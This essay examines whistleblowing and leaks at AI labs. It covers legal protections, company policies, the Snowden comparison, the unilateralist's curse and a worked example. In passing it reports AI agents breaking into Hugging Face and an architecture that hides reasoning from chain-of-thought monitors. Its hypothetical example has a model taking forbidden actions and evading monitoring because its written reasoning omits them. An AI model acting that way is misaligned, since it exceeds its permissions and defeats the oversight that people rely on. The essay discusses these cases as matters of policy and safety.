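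The principles cover different kinds of information, which William Saunders, one of the signatories, distinguishes in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. Trade secrets are details of how a system works that would help a competitor copy it. Confidential information is anything non-public, such as an internal discussion in which managers admit that they don't care whether their system makes fair decisions. The first principle covers opinions and public facts. The third adds confidential information but excludes trade secrets. The fourth, on Saunders's reading, covers all confidential information related to the concern, which can include trade secrets.

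#### When may an employee go public?

Under the fourth principle, employees remain free to take concerns to the public until their company creates an adequate anonymous process. They should then use that process first. If it fails, they may go public, but they should not release confidential information unnecessarily.

The letter does not define failure. In Saunders's easy case, company policy promises a response within 30 days, and an employee called Eve hears nothing in that time, then talks to a reporter while revealing as little as possible. In his example of abuse, Eve ignores a working process and posts a rant containing intellectual property. Cases between these are harder. Suppose the board answers on time, takes the concern seriously and decides that the risk is acceptable. Counting that as failure would allow any employee who loses an argument to go to the press, but not counting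 it would let a company keep a serious danger secret as long as it answered every complaint politely.

Saunders acknowledges that these principles are not laws and that the details need work. The independent organization could help with the hard cases, because it would have no stake in the company's decision. Saunders suggests that it might warn the public without revealing the details, by announcing that it had received several confidential concerns and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly on a particular issue.

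#### Trade secrets and unmanageable companies

James Ball, who reported on the Snowden files for *The Guardian*, describes the main objections in the Transformer article. Executives fear that broad protections would make their companies unmanageable or let staff release trade secrets "under the guise of whistleblowing". When OpenAI published its first whistleblowing policy in October 2024, it still prohibited revealing trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures, and cited the technology's importance to US national security. OpenAI's reply to the letter was milder. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that a spokesperson agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and that the company pointed to its anonymous hotline and safety committee.

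The trade secrets objection has little force against the first three principles. The third excludes trade secrets, and under the second the independent organization would have to keep what it learned confidential. It is stronger against the fourth. An employee can report a skipped safety test without explaining how the model works, but some dangers may be hard to describe without technical detail. The employee would then decide how much detail was necessary, and nobody can take back a trade secret once it is public.

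The worry about management is also reasonable, since labs make many safety decisions on which well-informed people disagree. Saunders would exclude complaints unrelated to risk, such as grievances about a manager, but that does not settle sincere disagreements about risk. Ball answers that, in his experience, whistleblowers usually raise a concern informally first, often more than once, and nearly all then try an official channel before they approach journalists or legislators. If so, good internal channels should reduce leaks.

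### What happens to whistleblowers?

Data from other industries partly support Ball. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers whistleblower cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Fifteen of the 30 whistleblowers first reported inside their organization, and fifteen first reported outside it. Many of those who began inside later went outside, and at least 25 of the 30 (83%) made their last report outside. The outside recipients were not necessarily journalists, so these figures do not measure how often people leaked to the press.

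Seventeen of the whistleblowers (57%) certainly suffered retaliation. Another three may have, which would raise the share to 67%, but the sources were unclear. Harassment was the most common form, followed by unjust dismissal. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43–57% of them.

Beri and Baker drew their cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American whistleblower support group. The sample therefore favors famous cases and, as they acknowledge, contains only successful ones. Such lists leave out employees whose manager quietly fixed the problem after one conversation, and those who gave up after the first rebuff. The study cannot show how often internal channels work, and its retaliation rate may be higher than the rate for whistleblowers in general, since a dramatic dismissal helps to make a case famous.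 They do cite an earlier study without this bias toward fame that also found whistleblowers moving toward more independent recipients over time.

### Which disclosures do the rules protect?

Since 2024, governments and companies have met some of the letter's demands. The California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in 2025. The EU's AI Act builds on a general Whistleblower Directive from 2019. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their own policies, and a proposed federal law, S. 1792, has been before Congress since 2025.

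| Rule | Who can use it | What they may report | To whom | If the employer retaliates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk; violations of the act's safety and transparency rules | State attorney general, federal authorities, supervisors, colleagues with power to investigate | Lawsuit, court orders against the employer, attorney's fees |
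| EU directive and AI Act | Current and former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers and others | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Employer, national and EU authorities; the public in limited circumstances | Remedies under national law; the employer must prove it had other grounds |
| OpenAI policy | Employees, contractors and others who work for the company | Misconduct; good-faith concerns that its AI could cause harm | Managers, the compliance team, an anonymous hotline, government bodies | Company discipline for those responsible |
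| Anthropic policy | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners | Suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | An internal channel that accepts anonymous reports | Company rule against retaliation |
| S. 1792 (proposed) | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law; poor responses to substantial and specific dangers; security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors | Labor Department complaint, then federal court; reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

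#### California

SB 53 protects some reports of dangers that break no law, which was the letter's main demand. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

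The act also makes more conduct illegal, and therefore reportable. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If one of them doesn't comply, a risk employee can report a violation of state law. A risk employee can also report a developer for making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

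SB 53's biggest limitation is who it protects. Suppose an engineer on a product team, with no responsibility for safety risks, discovers that a model could help make a nerve agent. If no law has been broken, SB 53 does not protect the engineer's report. Older California law protects employees outside SB 53's coverage when they report violations, including violations of SB 53, but not when they report dangers that break no law. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections before it passed, according to a California Legislature analysis. Snowden's position as a contractor in 2013 had shown how exposed contractors can be.

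Employees who do qualify have a fairly strong case in court, because they need to show only that their report probably contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. An officer or director accused in a report does not receive it. This channel resembles the one in the letter's second principle, but it does not include an independent organization.

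#### The European Union

The EU directive protects many more people, and it is the only rule in the table that can protect a disclosure to the press. The appendix to the policy of OpenAI (2026) summarizes when this applies:

- The person has already reported internally or to an authority, and nobody took appropriate action within the legal time limit.
- The person reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.
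- The person reasonably believes that going to an authority would lead to retaliation, or to the concealment or destruction of evidence.

The first condition closely resembles the right-to-warn letter's fourth principle and adds a deadline. The difficulty with Eve's case remains, because people can still disagree about whether the action was "appropriate". The second condition lets a whistleblower skip the earlier steps in an emergency, which the letter does not explicitly allow once a company has an adequate process.

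The directive still protects only reports of breaches of EU law, and not every danger involves a breach. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an employee who thinks a company has neglected a serious danger may have a breach to report. In November 2025 the EU launched an online tool that lets whistleblowers report AI concerns securely.

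#### Company policies

OpenAI's current policy, dated January 12, 2026, covers a wider range of dangers than SB 53. An employee needs only a reasonable belief that a safety concern deserves more attention, and the concern need not involve a broken law or a minimum number of deaths. Employees may go to a government body without telling the company first. But the policy lists "media leaks" as misconduct, so it does not permit employees to go to the press outside the EU exceptions. It also does not include independent experts among the outside authorities.

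In the policy, OpenAI promises less about what will happen to a safety report. Its compliance team consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team can refer the matter to senior leaders or to the board's safety committee. According to the policy, this is not a formal investigation, so an employee may learn that the appropriate people considered the danger but get no independent finding on whether they decided correctly.

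Ball criticized OpenAI's 2024 Raising Concerns Policy as vague and objected that reports went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new version the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. But OpenAI still enforces the policy against itself, which matters most when a complaint is about senior management.

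Anthropic's first published policy is much narrower. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing risks as its models become more capable. It therefore doesn't cover dangers that Anthropic never promised to address. AIWI notes that Anthropic handled other misconduct under policies it had not published. Neither Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, nor Meta answered Transformer's questions about whether they would publish their AI whistleblowing policies.

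### The proposed federal law

Three Republican and three Democratic U.S. senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in May 2025. It would protect workers throughout the United States, whatever their role. Companies could not use contracts to make workers give up these protections, or force them into private arbitration before they sought relief.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but identify several gaps. Their most important objection is that the U.S. Senate text protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger", rather than reports of the danger itself. A whistleblower might therefore have to show both that the danger was real and that the company handled it badly, while the company could claim that almost any response was appropriate. The bill reduces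 this problem by protecting people who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation, but courts would still have to decide what an appropriate response is. Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase "failure to appropriately respond".

The bill also leaves out many outside evaluators, the independent organizations that test AI companies' models. Their researchers may see a lab report test results selectively, but they work for the testing organization, not the lab. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

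The remedies may also be too small for this industry. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it, or roughly $245,000 to $317,000, in equity. The bill would double lost back pay, but courts have not settled whether back pay includes unvested equity. An employee could therefore win the case and still lose much of their compensation. The same kind of pressure made OpenAI's exit agreement effective.

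S. 1792 does not protect disclosures to the public. Gitau and colleagues propose exceptions much like the EU's, for cases where official channels have failed or would be futile, or where the danger is imminent and serious. The exceptions would not cover classified information, so they would not help an employee concerned about secret government work.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's page tracking the bill. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Whistleblower protection could also pass as part of a broader law. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that Representative Jay Obernolte published in June, includes a section forbidding retaliation against AI whistleblowers.

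## When is a leak from an AI lab justified, and when is it harmful?

A leak from an AI lab is easiest to justify when it exposes a serious danger the company is hiding, official channels have failed, and the leaker leaves out anything that would help someone else build or run the system. Leaking model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, is almost impossible to justify, because anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Most realistic cases fall between these, and the Snowden case is a better guide to some than to others.

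### How people use the Snowden case

Joshua Fox applied Snowden's example to AI in 2013, the year of the disclosures. *Snowdenizing UFAI*, his post on the forum LessWrong, proposed a whistleblower pledge for AI researchers. "UFAI" stands for "unfriendly AI", an advanced system whose goals conflict with human welfare. Signatories would promise to fight unsafe projects through internal channels, with outside allies, "or even by revealing the risks to the public".

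Fox focused more on managers' fear of leaks than on the leaks themselves. After Snowden, he noted, intelligence agencies began requiring two people to work together when opening sensitive files, and were probably turning away otherwise suitable recruits. Similar precautions would slow a secret AI project that distrusted its staff. If only a handful of people were good enough to build the AI, and many of them openly agreed with the pledge, the project might struggle to hire at all.

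Several commenters doubted this. One predicted that governments would hire people who hadn't signed, so the pledge would remove safety-minded staff from the projects that most needed them. Another said that about five million Americans held high security clearances, but perhaps ten or twenty had leaked for ethical reasons in two decades, too few to worry a sensible manager. Fox replied that bureaucracies overreact to a single scandal. Others warned that a government might respond to exposure by speeding up its project and hiding it better, or that a country whose staff were less likely to leak would pull ahead. One commenter suggested that people without technical skills should instead pledge money to anyone who suffered for exposing a dangerous project, which would help leakers without identifying them to employers beforehand.

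The objection about hiring is strong. Fox also assumed that distrust would mainly slow dangerous work, but safety researchers need to share files and argue openly too.

James Ball drew a different lesson from reporting on the Snowden files. Writing for Transformer in 2025, he argued that good internal channels could act as a "pressure valve", catching problems early and giving staff less reason to take documents outside the company. He admitted that, as a reporter, he benefits when companies ignore whistleblowers. Karl Koch, the founder of AIWI, told Ball that he also wanted companies to publish how often employees use these channels and what happens to their reports. Without this information, employees can hardly judge whether a channel works. One AI company responded to AIWI's campaign for more openness with a cease-and-desist letter. A few writers go much further and urge AI insiders to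 leak illegally, as Snowden did.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

#### State and corporate secrecy

Delmas's case against leaking state secrets depends on democratic authority, which AI companies lack. Their secrecy is based on contracts and property rights, so an employee who leaks may wrong the company but does not override a public decision. In this respect, an AI leaker needs less justification than Snowden did.

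The government had also briefed congressional committees and a court on the telephone program, while an AI company may have told nobody outside the company. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an op-ed by Koch (2026) with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, gives examples from OpenAI. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI disclosed its role only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. OpenAI kept another incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Koch and his co-authors support whistleblowers for a living, but others can check these events.

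Still, the public benefits when companies keep some secrets. Publishing a technique that criminals could use is unsafe, even though the company keeping it secret has no democratic authority.

#### Documented programs and forecast dangers

Snowden's documents proved that a program existed, and judges could compare it with the statute that was supposed to authorize it. But employees of AI labs often want to warn about what a future system might do. Experts disagree about such forecasts, and a leaked document rarely settles the disagreement.

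A leak in September 2026 illustrates the difficulty. The technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used a method called recurrent depth in part of Astra, its forthcoming model. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, explains why this caused alarm. A reasoning model normally writes out its intermediate steps as text, called a chain of thought, which developers read to catch unauthorized actions. With recurrent depth, the model runs its internal results through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything, so part of its reasoning never appears as text. In some studies, such designs matched standard ones with 50–90% less computing power.

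The architecture already existed, but its danger was largely a prediction. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues accused *The Information* of causing undue alarm and said OpenAI had limited the technique to keep Astra's reasoning legible. According to Koch, OpenAI's paper on GPT-6 Astra later described the model as harder to monitor. That supports the experts' concern but does not show that recurrent depth was the cause. Pachocki had said he expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture.

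Some leaks reveal things that have already happened, such as a skipped safety test, a concealed accident or a false public statement. Outsiders can check these much as they could check the Verizon order, and leaks about them most resemble Snowden's strongest case. When a leak instead warns of future harm, demanding equally solid proof could mean waiting until the harm has begun. But a leaker who relies on a forecast should be less confident, and has more reason to ask an independent expert first.

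#### Prison and dismissal

Snowden faced up to ten years in prison on each charge. An AI employee who talks to a reporter is more likely to be fired, be sued and lose equity. Stealing trade secrets is also a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, but prosecutors must prove an intent to benefit someone other than the owner economically. Someone who risks a job has a weaker excuse for fleeing the country or staying anonymous than someone who risks decades in prison, so it is reasonable to expect more accountability from AI leakers than from Snowden.

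Lower penalties have a drawback, though, because they deter fewer of the people who are wrong.

#### Documents and technical secrets

A leak of model weights gives recipients the model itself, whereas the PRISM slides Snowden leaked described a surveillance program without enabling readers to run it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that releasing weights is irreversible. A company that runs a model on its own servers can fix flaws and cut off customers who misuse it. It loses that control over copies made after the weights become public, and anyone with enough computing power can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

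Leaking a model's weights makes little sense as whistleblowing, because the public learns almost nothing from a file of numbers. An employee who thinks the model is dangerous would also be giving everyone access to it.

Details of a model's architecture are a harder case. *The Information*'s article informed the public of a real change that could affect monitoring. It may also have shown competitors that a cheaper design worked well enough for a leading model. If the main danger was that competitors would copy the design, the publicity could have made that more likely.

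Some of Snowden's files were also harmful in this respect, because they described methods that surveillance targets could learn to avoid. But an agency can replace a method it has lost, so that damage is easier to repair than the damage from a leaked model, which its developer cannot recall.

### If AI work becomes classified

Fox was imagining a secret government project, and if that project were classified, leaking from it would be much more like what Snowden did. Under a 2009 executive order, US officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. A company's work for a defense or intelligence agency can therefore be classified, but its private research doesn't become classified just because it is dangerous.

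An AI lab employee with a clearance who told a reporter about classified work could be charged under the Espionage Act, which allows no public-interest defense. The employee could still use authorized channels, such as inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees. Since 2018, federal law has forbidden reprisals against intelligence contractors who use these channels, a protection Snowden did not have.

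The arguments for and against leaking would both become stronger. Secrecy would have democratic authority behind it, and a leak would be more likely to help a hostile government. But independent scientists without clearances could no longer examine the evidence, and the public would again depend on the kind of closed-door oversight that failed to question the telephone program adequately. Giving some outside experts clearances before the work began would reduce this problem.

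### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

Even in a private company, it can be unclear whether sharing information is a leak or ordinary work. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was METR's technical contact. On September 12, Sam Altman endorsed giving independent evaluators "employee-like access".

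*The Wall Street Journal* reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed three employees, who turned out to be Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg source who said they had allegedly given company details, including some about how OpenAI's systems are built, to an outside group that tests AI models. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI later alleged a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations. The company gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

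The three responded on October 8 with a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny that they were the source of *The Information*'s article about Astra. They write that the article undermined their own work on getting companies to limit unmonitorable designs. They also say they do not believe they dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. In the letter and in social media posts, they gave separate accounts:

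- **Korbak** says OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, and he made every effort to follow them.
- **Balesni** says OpenAI told him that he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations. He was working on a cross-company commitment to keep models monitorable. He says he coordinated with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing materials.
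- **Wang** says the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

OpenAI replied the next day that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. It said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, according to The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026).

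OpenAI has not published that investigation, so outsiders don't know what information the three allegedly shared, who received it, which rules they allegedly broke or whether any harm followed. The two sides could even agree on some of the facts. For example, Korbak might have given METR technical details that he thought the investigation required but OpenAI thought he should have withheld. The dispute would then be about whether he had permission to share them, and if he did, there was no leak. Calling any of the three a leaker or a whistleblower would be premature.

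An employer can have good reasons to keep personnel findings private, but silence leaves the remaining staff unsure of the rules. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said in 2024 that the company had fired him over a memo he shared with outside researchers after removing what he considered sensitive. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* covers the dispute. If Aschenbrenner's account is right, an employee's own redactions offer little protection when the company later disagrees about what was sensitive.

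Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but on November 16 the company announced agreements with METR and three other organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The protocols cover discussions with employees, disputes and publication, so they may provide the clearer rules requested in the letter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged.

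### The unilateralist's curse and the cost of silence

Even honest, careful insiders can leak too much as a group. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). Suppose several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each relies on their own estimate of whether it would do good. One person is enough to take the action, so whether it happens depends on whoever has the most favorable estimate, however many others disagree. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the value of the prize.

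Suppose a leak would do more harm than good, and 20 insiders each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial and leaking it. The chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. In practice, insiders share evidence and influence each other, so their errors are not fully independent. If all 20 always erred together, the chance would be 5%.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position talk to each other, treat others' decisions not to act as evidence against acting, or defer to the group or an institution. If a leak required two of the 20 insiders to make the same mistake independently, the chance of a mistaken leak would fall from 64% to about 26%. If it required three, the chance would be under 8%.

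But by the same arithmetic, a justified warning may never be given. Suppose a leak would do good and all 20 insiders know it, but each has only a 5% chance of being willing to risk their career. The chance that nobody speaks is then 36%, and it rises to about 86% if only three people know about the danger. Fear spreads more easily than errors of judgment, because one public dismissal can frighten everyone at once. The high rate of retaliation in Beri and Baker's cases suggests this fear is often reasonable.

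This weakens the advice to treat colleagues' inaction as evidence, since they may privately agree that the public should know but be too afraid to act. Asking them in confidence is more informative than observing their silence. The equity they all hold may still influence their opinions, so the most useful second opinion would come from a competent outsider with no stake in the company.

### A worked example

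Suppose an engineer tests a new model 200 times. It takes a forbidden action in 30 runs, and the company's monitoring system misses 18 of them because the model's written reasoning leaves out what it is doing. Managers plan to release the model in a month and tell customers that the monitoring is reliable. The engineer has written a report that describes both these findings and the architecture that lets the model evade monitoring.

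The wrong is serious because the engineer has measured the failure and the company is about to mislead its customers. The other three tests (internal channels, limited disclosure and accountability) depend on who receives the report.

| Recipient | What to send | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | The full report | It can stop the release, and nothing leaves the company | Directors may side with management |
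| Regulator | The full report, in confidence | It is independent and may have legal powers | It may lack expertise or act too slowly |
| Outside evaluator | The full report if company rules allow, otherwise only the results | It can repeat the tests | The company may treat the contact as misconduct |
| Journalist | The results and release plan, without the architecture | Publicity puts pressure on the company | The engineer has little legal protection, and the journalist may be unable to verify the claims |
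| Everyone | The full report | The company cannot suppress it | Competitors can copy the design, and nobody can undo the release |

The engineer would naturally start with the board, asking for an answer well before the release date. If the directors delay the release and order new tests, a leak would not be justified. The engineer may not need to wait for the board before approaching a regulator, since some company policies, including OpenAI's, let employees go directly to government bodies.

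An outside evaluator is probably the best judge of the technical claim and the best protection against the unilateralist's curse. The OpenAI dismissals are a reason to get written permission before sharing anything. Sharing information with the evaluator without permission would be a leak, though a much less risky one than publication, provided the evaluator kept the architecture confidential.

Going to a journalist would be justified if the board and the regulator failed to act and the release was close. Readers need to know that the monitor missed 18 of 30 forbidden actions and that managers knew this, but not how to build the model. If the company called the redacted story misleading, the journalist could answer that a regulator had the full report and ask the company to release its own test results. The engineer should tell the journalist who they are, so that someone can check their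 position and motives, even if the article doesn't name them.

Publishing the full report fails the test of limited disclosure even if every other channel has failed, because the redacted version gives the public nearly everything it needs. Publishing it in full also removes the last chance for someone else to catch a mistake. If the release were only a day away, the engineer would have good reason to contact the board, the regulator and a journalist at once, but still no reason to publish the architecture.
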